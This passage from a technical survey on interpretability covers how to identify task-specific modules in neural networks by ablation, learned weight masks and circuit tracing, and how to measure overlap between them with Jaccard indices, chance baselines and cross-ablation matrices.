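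If two tasks both rely on u and v, the procedure may assign u to one task and v to the other. The measured overlap would then be zero, even though both tasks use the two neurons in the same way.

### Where to put the cut-off

Neurons can be selected by rank, which keeps a fixed number or percentage of them, or by effect size, which keeps every neuron whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 1 percentage point. The two methods differ most when tasks depend on different numbers of neurons. Suppose that in a network of ten neurons, task A depends on two that score 40 points each, and task B depends on eight that score 6 points each. If each module contains the top four neurons, the module for A includes two irrelevant ones and the module for B leaves out half of the neurons that matter. With a threshold of 1 point, the module for A has two neurons and the module for B has eight.

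The rank rule makes modules easy to compare because they all have the same size, but it hides how widely a task is distributed. The effect-size rule preserves this information but depends on the scale of the metric. A 5-point drop means something different on a task where the intact network scores 95% than on one where it scores 30% and guessing would give 25%, because in the second case the network loses its entire margin over chance. Dividing each drop by the intact network's margin over chance makes thresholds more comparable across tasks.

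A researcher can also look for the smallest set of neurons or weights that is sufficient to preserve nearly all of the network's performance. This avoids choosing an arbitrary module size, but it requires a search over possible sets.

### Learned masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) carried out such a search in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by training a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which weights to keep. They masked weights rather than neurons because a neuron can simply pass along the results of separate computations that use different weights.

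Their method first trains the network and then freezes its weights. Each weight i gets a number lᵢ, and the weight stays in place with probability σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), initially 0.9. At each training step, the method draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked network on one task, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

task loss + α · Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term favors removing weights, so a weight tends to remain only if it is necessary for the task. A strict choice between zero and one has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. After training, it keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. The mask can't contain fractions such as 0.3, because these would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes.

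Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the full problem and increasing α until performance began to fall, then reducing it slightly. Repeated masks for the same task were similar, with an average Jaccard index of 0.93 in an image network. Keeping only the weights a mask selects tests whether they are sufficient for the task, and inverting the mask to remove only those weights tests whether they are necessary.

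They applied the method to two arithmetic problems. In the first, a network had to add or multiply two numbers using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the second, it had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. All results were modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. They tested feedforward networks, in which information passes straight from input to output, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs after removing the weights selected for one task:

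| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 2% | 1% |

The modules for the two sums shared few weights, although both perform the same operation on the same range of numbers, so the networks had learned addition twice. Addition and multiplication shared more weights, mainly in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on what the task computes. Low overlap therefore does not show that two modules do different things.

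To check whether the masks were biased against finding shared weights, Csordás and colleagues took a trained network and copied the input and output weights for one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two. The masks for the two sums then shared almost all of their hidden weights, so the method can detect sharing.

The multiplication module had 3.8 times as many weights as the addition module. Even if it had contained every addition weight, their Jaccard index could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or about 0.26. A rank cut-off would have made the two modules the same size and hidden this difference.

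Image networks also had weights that mattered mainly for one class. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, leaving out one class at a time. They left the output layer unmasked, so the mask could not simply disconnect the missing class's output. In a simple network, performance on the missing class fell by 40–60%, while the other classes lost little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which often have a similar blue background.

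A mask might create an ability rather than reveal an existing one. Earlier work had shown that a mask alone can make a network with random, untrained weights perform some tasks reasonably well. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking roughly half of a network and leaving the rest intact. If the mask had created a new computation, the two halves should no longer have worked together. Performance fell only slightly in nearly all cases. The exception was the largest feedforward network on the two-sums problem, which may have combined several alternative pathways.

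The same problem gives a real example of redundancy. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden-layer weights of one sum's module and left the input and output layers intact, accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums. When they also restricted the input and output layers to the weights in the full problem's mask, the feedforward network's accuracy on the affected sum was 7%. So whether those hidden weights counted as necessary depended on which other weights remained.

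### Modules from responses and modules from effects

In their 2022 comparison of clustering rules, Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested directly whether neurons that respond alike also have similar effects. They computed four measures of similarity between each pair of neurons in a hidden layer. They call the first two measures in the table upstream, because they concern how inputs drive the neurons, and the last two downstream, because they concern how the neurons affect the output or the loss, the error that training reduces.

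| Measure | Similarity of neurons i and j |
|---|---|
| Covariance | Size of the covariance between hᵢ and hⱼ over all inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Size of the average of (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x) |
| Output sensitivity | Size of the average of (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |
| Loss Hessian | Size of the average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Here x is the input, y the output and L the loss. The dot means multiplying two lists of gradients entry by entry and adding the results. The Hessian measure is high if changing one neuron alters how much the loss depends on the other. Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), where Sᵢᵢ is neuron i's similarity to itself, so there are eight measures in total.

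For each measure, they searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score Q, which Béna and Goodman used for connections and which here applies to similarities:

Q = Σ over clusters of [share of all similarity inside the cluster − (cluster's share of all similarity)²]

Suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs. The similarities add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 lies within the pairs, a share of 0.8. Each pair accounts for half of the total, so the squared terms add up to 0.5, and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

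Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 feedforward networks to recognize handwritten digits. Their main experiment used two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Another used wider layers of 256 neurons, and a third used five layers of 64. In the main experiment, they trained nine networks for each of 30 settings and discarded 21 of the 270 because their accuracy was below 80%. The settings varied three constraints: dropout, from 5% to 70% of neurons; an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights; and an L2 penalty, which adds up their squares.

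Clusters agreed among upstream measures and among downstream measures, but rarely between the two kinds. The same was true in the wider and deeper networks. A network might have several equally good clusterings, so Lange and colleagues also took the clusters from one measure and calculated their Q using the similarities from another. The results were broadly the same. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while upstream measures came to agree only through training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two kinds.

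The four-neuron network shows how such a disagreement can arise. By input sensitivity, h₁ is similar to h₂ but not at all to h₃ or h₄, because it is never active when they are. This gives the correct two clusters. By output sensitivity, all four neurons are equally similar, because each has an outgoing weight of 1 or −1 and the gradient is the same whether or not the neuron is active. Ablation does separate the tasks, because zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. The downstream measures are therefore not equivalent to ablation, and their disagreement with the upstream measures doesn't show how often ablation and activation methods would disagree. Digit recognition is also a single task with no obvious division into parts, so the clusters found there are not modules for separate tasks.

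Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, but in the main experiment it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, but it made neurons in the same cluster near-copies of one another, possibly so that one could replace another that was turned off. The researchers had also expected the L2 penalty to make little difference, but it raised Q, while the L1 penalty had a weaker effect than they had predicted. In the wider networks, dropout's lead was much smaller, and a stronger L1 penalty began to raise Q on the downstream measures. In the deeper networks, dropout's lead on the upstream measures was larger than in the main experiment.

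These near-copies resemble the neurons u and v. If dropout produces them, single-neuron ablation will tend to underestimate the importance of neurons in networks trained with dropout. Someone comparing modules between networks trained with and without dropout could then mistake redundancy for a difference in specialization. Removing all the weights that only one class needs avoids this problem, because it removes the copies together. In Csordás and colleagues' image experiment, this removal did more damage to the network trained with dropout than to the one trained without it.

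### Selective neurons and important neurons

Several studies have tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than less selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues had found that networks with more selective neurons generalized no better to new data, and sometimes worse. Their ablations also suggested that highly selective neurons were no more important than others. Amjad and colleagues found the same that year when they ablated neurons one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they ablated increasing numbers of neurons together. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this difference to redundancy.

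Evidence from language networks was also mixed. One network had a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but Donnelly and Roegiest found in 2019 that ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. The same year, Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

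Lesioning groups of neurons gives clearer evidence that selective neurons have distinct functions in at least one vision network. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network that learned to tell images apart without category labels. Setting its face-selective neurons to zero impaired recognition differently from setting its scene-selective neurons to zero. Results from language models vary, and the localizer experiments of AlKhamissi and colleagues conflict with those of Jamaa and colleagues. Selectivity can help researchers choose which neurons to test, but they still need to run the ablation.

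Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons, because it removes them from a network that developed with them present. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by penalizing class selectivity during training. Networks could largely do without it, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance. Selective neurons may still be important in networks trained without the penalty. A module describes what one particular network relies on, and that network may rely heavily on neurons that a differently trained one would never have developed.

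## Measuring the overlap between modules

Once researchers have identified a module for each task, they can compare the modules with the Jaccard index or the overlap coefficient. To interpret the result, they also need to know how much overlap to expect by chance.

### The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient

For two modules A and B,

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

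where |A ∩ B| is the number of neurons in both modules, |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one of them, and min(|A|, |B|) is the size of the smaller module. Some papers call these measures intersection over union and intersection over minimum. Both are 0 when the modules share nothing. The Jaccard index reaches 1 only when the modules are identical, whereas the overlap coefficient reaches 1 whenever one module contains the other.

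Suppose module A has 100 neurons, module B has 50, and they share 20. Together they contain 130 distinct neurons, so the Jaccard index is 20/130, or 0.154. The overlap coefficient is 20/50, or 0.40. The highest Jaccard index possible for modules of these sizes is 50/100, or 0.5, which occurs when A contains all of B. Someone who compares 0.154 with a maximum of 1 will underestimate how much the modules share.

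For modules of equal size, the two measures rank pairs the same way, because an overlap coefficient of c corresponds to a Jaccard index of c/(2 − c). A coefficient of 0.6, for example, corresponds to an index of 0.43. For modules of unequal size, the rankings can differ. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) identified neurons specific to each of 21 languages in the model Llama-3.1. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, which is 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, which is 76.5% of the Dutch set but only 59.0% of the Afrikaans set. The overlap coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.763 and 0.765. The Jaccard indices, calculated from these percentages, are about 0.61 and 0.50. The second is lower because the Afrikaans set has nearly 100 more neurons than the Dutch set.

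The overlap coefficient is useful for checking whether a small module is part of a larger one, but it is a poor measure of separation when one module is very large. A module with 500 of the 1,000 neurons will contain, on average, half of any small set chosen at random.

### Overlap without a cut-off

Both measures treat a neuron just above the cut-off as a full member and a neuron just below it as irrelevant. A graded alternative, the weighted Jaccard index, uses every neuron's importance score:

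graded overlap = Σᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σᵢ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's scores for the two tasks, with negative scores set to zero. If the two tasks use different metrics, the researcher first divides each list of scores by its total. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary Jaccard index.

Suppose four neurons score 10, 6, 5 and 1 on task A and 10, 5, 6 and 1 on task B. If each module contains the top two neurons for its task, the modules share only the first neuron, and their Jaccard index is 1/3. The graded overlap is 21/23, or about 0.91, which better reflects how similar the two lists are.

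But the graded measure can also mislead, because many tiny scores can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 neurons score 1 on task A, ten different neurons score 1 on task B, and all other scores are 0.05 because of noise. The tasks share no important neurons, yet their graded overlap is 50/69, or 0.72. Shuffling one task's scores among the neurons reveals the problem, because the overlap stays at about 0.72.

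### Chance overlap

If A and B are random sets from a network of N neurons, they share |A| · |B| / N neurons on average. In the example with modules of 100 and 50, that is 5. The number of shared neurons follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its standard deviation is

√( |B| · p · (1 − p) · (N − |B|) / (N − 1) ), where p = |A| / N.

The standard deviation is about 2.1 neurons, so the observed overlap of 20 is about seven standard deviations above the 5 expected by chance. Rescaling the overlap so that chance is 0 and the highest possible value is 1 gives (20 − 5)/(50 − 5), or about 0.33.

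The chance level rises quickly as the cut-off becomes more generous. If each of two random sets contains a fraction f of the neurons, they share a fraction f² and together cover 2f − f². Their Jaccard index is therefore about

f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f).

| Fraction of neurons in each module | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
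| 25% | 14.3% |

A Jaccard index of 10% is 200 times the chance level if each module contains the top 0.1% of neurons, but below chance if each contains the top 25%. Raw overlaps from papers with different cut-offs therefore can't be compared directly.

Some published overlaps are below chance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) selected the top 2% of neurons for each of several languages in three models. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 1.0%, but the highest value for any pair of languages was 0.29%, and most were below 0.1%. The assignment rule could cause this if it ranks neurons by how strongly they favor one language over the others, because few neurons can then rank near the top for two languages.

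### Preserving the layers

The chance formula assumes that a module's neurons could come from anywhere in the network, but modules for different tasks often concentrate in the same layers. This alone makes them share more neurons than the formula predicts.

Suppose the 1,000 neurons form ten layers of 100, and both modules lie entirely in layers 7 and 8. Module A has 50 neurons in each of these layers and module B has 25. If a module has a_l neurons in layer l, the other has b_l, and the layer has n_l in total, the expected number of shared neurons is

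Σ_l a_l · b_l / n_l = 2 × (50 × 25 / 100) = 25.

The observed overlap of 20 is seven standard deviations above the uniform chance level but slightly below this one. The tasks use the same layers, but within those layers they show no tendency to use the same neurons.

Researchers apply this baseline by drawing many random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real modules, then comparing the overlap between those sets with the real overlap. This is a stricter test of sharing than the uniform baseline when the modules are concentrated in the same layers. If they are concentrated in different layers, the expected overlap drops toward zero, and a low observed overlap may show only that the tasks use different depths of the network. When the units are of several types, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, the random sets should also have the same proportion of each type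 as the real modules.

### Overlap across 46 tasks

Han and colleagues measured the Jaccard index between the modules for 20 formal reasoning tasks, 8 language tasks, 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed in one detail and had different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". With the cut-off at the top 0.1%, each module had between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. They left a task out of a model's results if the model answered both inputs correctly in fewer than 60% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

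The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. On average, two tasks from the same domain had a Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. In every model, the within-domain figure was 3.5 to 5.9 times the cross-domain figure. Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

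Most of the pairs in the within-domain average come from formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make 190 pairs, while the other three domains together make 100. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the average from 12.9% to 11.4%. Some of the pairs are also near-duplicates, such as addition in digits and addition in words. But Han and colleagues report that less similar tasks in the same domain, such as mathematics and code, shared substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains.

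Han and colleagues conclude that the domains rely on largely distinct neurons, but this is true only relative to the overlap within domains. They do not report a baseline of random sets, but the formula above gives a chance level of 0.05% for two sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons, so an overlap of 3.0% is about 60 times chance. In the smallest model, a module has 1,311 neurons. Two modules with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 300 of them, and two with an index of 3.0% share about 76. Two random modules would share one or two.

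The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, so a baseline that accounts for layer would be higher than 0.05%, but probably still far below 3.0%. If every module were spread evenly over the same quarter of the layers, the chance level would be 0.2%. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that rank highly on nearly every task, either because they help to produce answers of any kind or because their activations are unusually large. The prompts may also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks put two solved examples before the question, and physical reasoning had the highest average overlap with other domains, at 4.7%.

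Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with four cut-offs. The last column here is calculated from the chance formula:

| Neurons in each module | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Within-domain overlap exceeded cross-domain overlap at every cut-off, but the ratio between them fell from 5.4 to 1.4 as the sets of neurons grew. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this fall. It can't explain much of it, because subtracting the chance level at the 5% cut-off leaves overlaps of 11.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of only 1.5. They also give a better explanation, which is that the most important neurons are specialized and the less important ones are more widely shared. How modular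 a model looks therefore depends on how far down the ranking the researcher goes.

The GPT-2 baseline suggests that the tasks and method alone do not produce the divisions among the reasoning domains. GPT-2 showed a weaker version of the pattern, with within-domain overlap 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and its statistical significance was borderline. GPT-2 could do most of the language tasks, but in the reasoning domains it answered both inputs correctly in only 3% to 9% of pairs, usually because it gave the same answer to both.

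GPT-2 is an imperfect baseline because it differs from the other models in size as well as ability. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% contains only about 37, and a single shared neuron gives a Jaccard index of 1.4%. A better baseline would be a model of similar size to the others that had failed to learn the reasoning tasks.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, and a network might use the same neurons for similar text whatever the task. Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and clustered the tasks by each:

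| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence vectors from SBERT, a model trained to compare meanings | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors from GloVe | 0.36 |
| Shared words, weighted by rarity | 0.12 |
| Input vectors from one of the six models | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues also predicted each pair's neuron overlap from how similar the prompts were and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. Belonging to the same domain predicted higher overlap whichever similarity measure they used. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity in meaning may therefore account for a good part of the domain effect, although the results suggest it does not account for all of it.

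### Larger circuits and coarser units

Some studies find much higher overlaps than Han and colleagues did. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on sequences of symbols, such as copying a sequence, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept the activations needed for it and replaced the rest with their means. The remaining activations formed a circuit, a part of a model that reproduces its behavior on a task.

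Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. For the operations reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end), the index was between 0.36 and 0.42, and the overlap coefficient was about 0.60.

These figures look far larger than 3.0%, but the circuits were also far larger than the top 0.1% of neurons. The copy circuit kept about 13% of the activations, the repeat circuit about 20%, and the circuit for prepend, which places one sequence before another, 39%. For random sets that contain fractions f and g, the expected Jaccard index is about

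f · g / (f + g − f · g).

For the copy and prepend circuits, this gives 0.11, and the largest possible value is 0.34. A Jaccard index of 0.25 is therefore only about two to three times chance, while the cross-domain overlap in Han and colleagues' models is about 60 times chance.

Even this comparison may overstate the overlap between circuits. For operations on a single sequence, the circuits typically kept less than 10% of the activations in the decoder's MLP blocks and self-attention. They kept more of the cross-attention, which brings information from the input into the output. Two such circuits would share many activations even if their cross-attention activations were chosen at random, so the baseline should match the circuits by component type as well as by layer.

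Random variation in training the masks probably had little effect on these results. When Mondorf and colleagues trained five masks for prepend from different random seeds, the circuits were identical. Replacing activations with zero instead of the mean had a larger effect, producing noticeably different circuits for the same operation.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured overlap in language models that evaluate text. The tasks included rating a sentence's grammar, rating the similarity of two sentences, and judging the quality of an answer. They scored the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, using a form of attribution patching that also covers connections between positions in the text, and kept the 200 highest-scoring connections as the circuit. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for different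 tasks had Jaccard indices of about 49% to 62% for the heads and blocks but only 16% to 42% for the connections. Different tasks can use many of the same heads and blocks but connect them differently.

Feldhus and colleagues measured a lower and an upper reference point for overlap. The lower one is the overlap between random sets of connections, which ranged from 0.5% to 6.8%. For the upper one, they split the data for a task in half, traced a circuit from each half, and compared the two circuits. With the top 100 connections in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits overlapped by 77% for sentence similarity but only 26% for judgments of answer quality. An overlap of 25% between answer quality and another task would therefore be about as high as the overlap between two circuits for answer quality itself.

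They also traced circuits with a variant of their method that calculates gradients differently. For the same task, the circuits from the two versions shared 42% of their connections on average. Under the original method, the circuits for the most similar pair of different tasks overlapped at least as much. In a small comparison, circuits from a third method, which tests connections one at a time, shared only 2% to 3% of connections with those from the original.

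Measured overlap also depends on the size of the units compared. In the Gemma-2 models that Li and Subramani studied, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks had Jaccard indices between 0.62 and 1.00 across tasks under one attribution method. The circuits for a Boolean logic task and for identifying a sentence's indirect object were identical. In the neuron-level analysis, the average overlap between tasks did not exceed 0.12 in any model at any cut-off. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without sharing any neurons in it.

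The overlap also depended heavily on Li and Subramani's second cut-off, the share of examples in which a component must be selected. Under their other attribution method, the average overlap between circuits of heads and blocks fell from about 0.38 when the cut-off was half of the examples to nearly zero when it was all of them, because the circuits became much smaller.

### The cross-ablation matrix

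Counting shared neurons does not show how much each task depends on them. To measure functional overlap, researchers ablate the module for task A and test the network on task B, for every pair of tasks. The results form a cross-ablation matrix, with a row for each ablated module and a column for each tested task:

D(A, B) = intact network's accuracy on B − accuracy on B without A's module

The diagonal entry D(B, B) is the damage to task B from ablating B's own module, and it serves as a reference. If D(A, B) is close to zero, the network can perform B without A's module. If it is close to D(B, B), ablating A's module damages B about as much as ablating B's own. Unlike the Jaccard index, the matrix need not be symmetric.

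Han and colleagues filled in this matrix except for the diagonal. While a model worked on the tested task, they gave the neurons in the other task's module the activations that they would have on the alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table compares these effects with the overlaps:

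| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Drop on other domains' tasks when this domain's neurons are ablated | Drop on this domain's tasks when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
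| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Both measures show the same broad pattern, with language as the most separate domain. But overlap only roughly predicts how much damage ablation does. Physical reasoning tasks shared more neurons with one another than language tasks did, yet within-domain ablation did less damage. For social reasoning, the difference between within-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce the average within-domain drop from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

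The cut-off affects functional overlap too. In Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for a task lowered scores by 18.3 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points, so a module of that size for one kind of reasoning is clearly important to other kinds.

The replacement value also changes the size of the drops. An activation from the alternative input pushes the model toward the wrong answer, whereas a mean or zero mostly removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain drop for formal reasoning was 32.9 points with alternative values, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. Within-domain damage exceeded cross-domain damage with all three, so the finding of specialization does not depend on the replacement value.

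### When set overlap and functional overlap disagree

A researcher can also test whether A's module is sufficient for B by ablating everything else. This can give the opposite result from ablating A's module. Suppose task A depends on neurons 1 to 9, task B depends on neurons 1 to 8 and neuron 10, and each task fails if it loses any of its neurons. The modules share eight of the ten neurons they cover, so their Jaccard index is 0.8. Ablating A's module makes B fail, which suggests complete functional overlap. Keeping only A's module removes neuron 10, so B fails again, which suggests no overlap.

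Mondorf and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy when they tested whether each circuit alone could perform the other operations. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift were among the most similar by shared activations. Yet the reverse circuit performed reverse with 96% accuracy, swap with 1%, and shift with 0%. The swap circuit performed reverse with 27% accuracy. Sharing 60% of the smaller circuit's activations did not help much if the operation also needed the rest.

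The results also showed an asymmetry that a symmetric measure cannot detect. The repeat circuit performed copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not perform repeat. This makes sense because repeating a sequence involves copying it.

The choice of metric can make modules appear to overlap in function. Mondorf and colleagues compared the copy circuit's outputs on the swap task with those of the full model, on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. The score was 0.64 over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap require different symbols. The circuit had continued to copy, which is correct on the swap task for every symbol except the first and last.

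Combining two circuits can produce an ability that neither has alone. Mondorf and colleagues found that neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, which repeats only the last symbol of a sequence. When they kept the activations from both circuits, the model performed echo with 78% accuracy. The abilities of separate circuits therefore do not predict what their union can do.

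Modules with no shared neurons can still overlap functionally. Suppose task A depends on ten early neurons, and task B depends on the same ten, which contribute 3 percentage points each to its performance, and on ten later neurons, which contribute 5 points each. If a task's module is defined as the ten neurons that contribute most to it, B's module contains only the later neurons, and its Jaccard index with A's module is zero. But ablating A's module would lower B's performance by 30 points if the effects add up. *Decodable But Not Detachable* also provides evidence that low set overlap is not enough to show functional separation. The neuron sets for different school subjects had Jaccard indices below 1.7% in all three models, but there were no functional modules at the level of subjects.

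Cross-ablation results also need to be compared with the effect of ablating random sets of components. Feldhus and colleagues identified the heads and blocks that models used both when rating a text from 1 to 5 and when giving a verdict such as yes or no. Gradually ablating the connections among these shared components eventually destroyed the models' ability to rate texts. When the researchers set the shared components to zero, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%. Ablating random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks reduced it to 20%, about the level of guessing on questions with four options, so the drop to 48% is not good evidence that judging text and recalling facts have much in common.

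In four of the five models, ablating the shared components did less damage than ablating random sets on almost every knowledge test. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with a fall to 56% after random ablation, so its components for judging text did seem to matter for recalling facts.

The random sets matched the shared components in number and type but not in layer. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas a random set could include early blocks on which all later processing depends. In Qwen2.5-14B, the clinical score after random ablation had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across three draws, so the score depended heavily on which blocks were ablated. If the random sets had come from the same layers as the shared components, ablating the shared components might not have looked less damaging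 than ablating random ones.

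## Separate functions carried by the same neurons

Two tasks can depend on exactly the same neurons and still use separate computations, because a computation can lie along a direction that mixes neurons. Suppose a network has to report two independent signals, u and v, and stores them in two neurons as

h₁ = (u + v)/√2
h₂ = (u − v)/√2

The later part of the network recovers the signals by computing

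z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = u
z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = v

Both neurons carry both signals, so the modules for u and v are identical and their Jaccard index is 1. Ablation seems to confirm the overlap, because removing either neuron makes both outputs wrong. If u is 3 and v is 1, setting h₁ to zero changes the outputs to 1 and −1, and setting h₂ to zero changes them to 2 and 2.

But z₁ and z₂ correspond to the neurons' axes rotated by 45 degrees, and a researcher can ablate those directions instead. To ablate z₁, the researcher converts the activations to z₁ and z₂, sets z₁ to zero, and converts back. The network then outputs 0 for u and still outputs 1 for v. Ablating z₂ does the reverse, so a network with complete neuron overlap shows a perfect double dissociation.

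### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues generalize this example. They multiply the list of activations h by a square matrix Q to get new coordinates z = Qh, and divide these into a block for task A, a block for task B, and a residual block for everything else. They define three levels of separation according to what Q is allowed to do.

At the first level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons, as in an ordinary functional module. At the second level, Q can be any rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. At the third level, Q can be any invertible linear map within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the activity. Each level includes the one before it.

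The third level is necessary when functions lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose the network stores h₁ = u + 0.6v and h₂ = 0.8v, and recovers u as h₁ − 0.75h₂. The directions for u and v are 53 degrees apart. Ablating h₂ to remove v also changes the recovered value of u to u + 0.6v. No rotation gives one coordinate that depends only on u and another that depends only on v. The linear map z₁ = h₁ − 0.75h₂, z₂ = 1.25h₂ does, because z₁ equals u and z₂ equals v.

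The limit is on the map's condition number, the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest. This is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the map in this example. To separate two functions stored with equal strength along directions at an angle θ, a map needs a condition number of at least 1/tan(θ/2), or about 115 for directions 1 degree apart. Limiting the condition number therefore stops the method from counting two nearly parallel directions as separate functions.

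### Learning and scoring a decomposition

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learn Q together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the correct answers for task A from A's block alone and another that must do the same for task B from B's block. At the neuron level, they either rank the neurons by fractional task variance or search for a better assignment. They start the rotation from the ranking and the linear map from the learned rotation. Training lasts 2,000 passes. Every 100 passes, they measure how much ablating each block damages its own task, and they keep the best version.

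They then run the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, they convert the activations to z, set one block to zero, convert back, and let the network continue. The double dissociation index (DDI) summarizes the results:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Δ₁ˢᵉˡ and Δ₂ˢᵉˡ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ and Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ are the collateral drops when the other task's block is missing. The first two are the diagonal entries of a cross-ablation matrix, and the last two are the off-diagonal entries. The formula takes the smaller intended drop and the larger collateral drop, so a high score requires both ablations to be selective.

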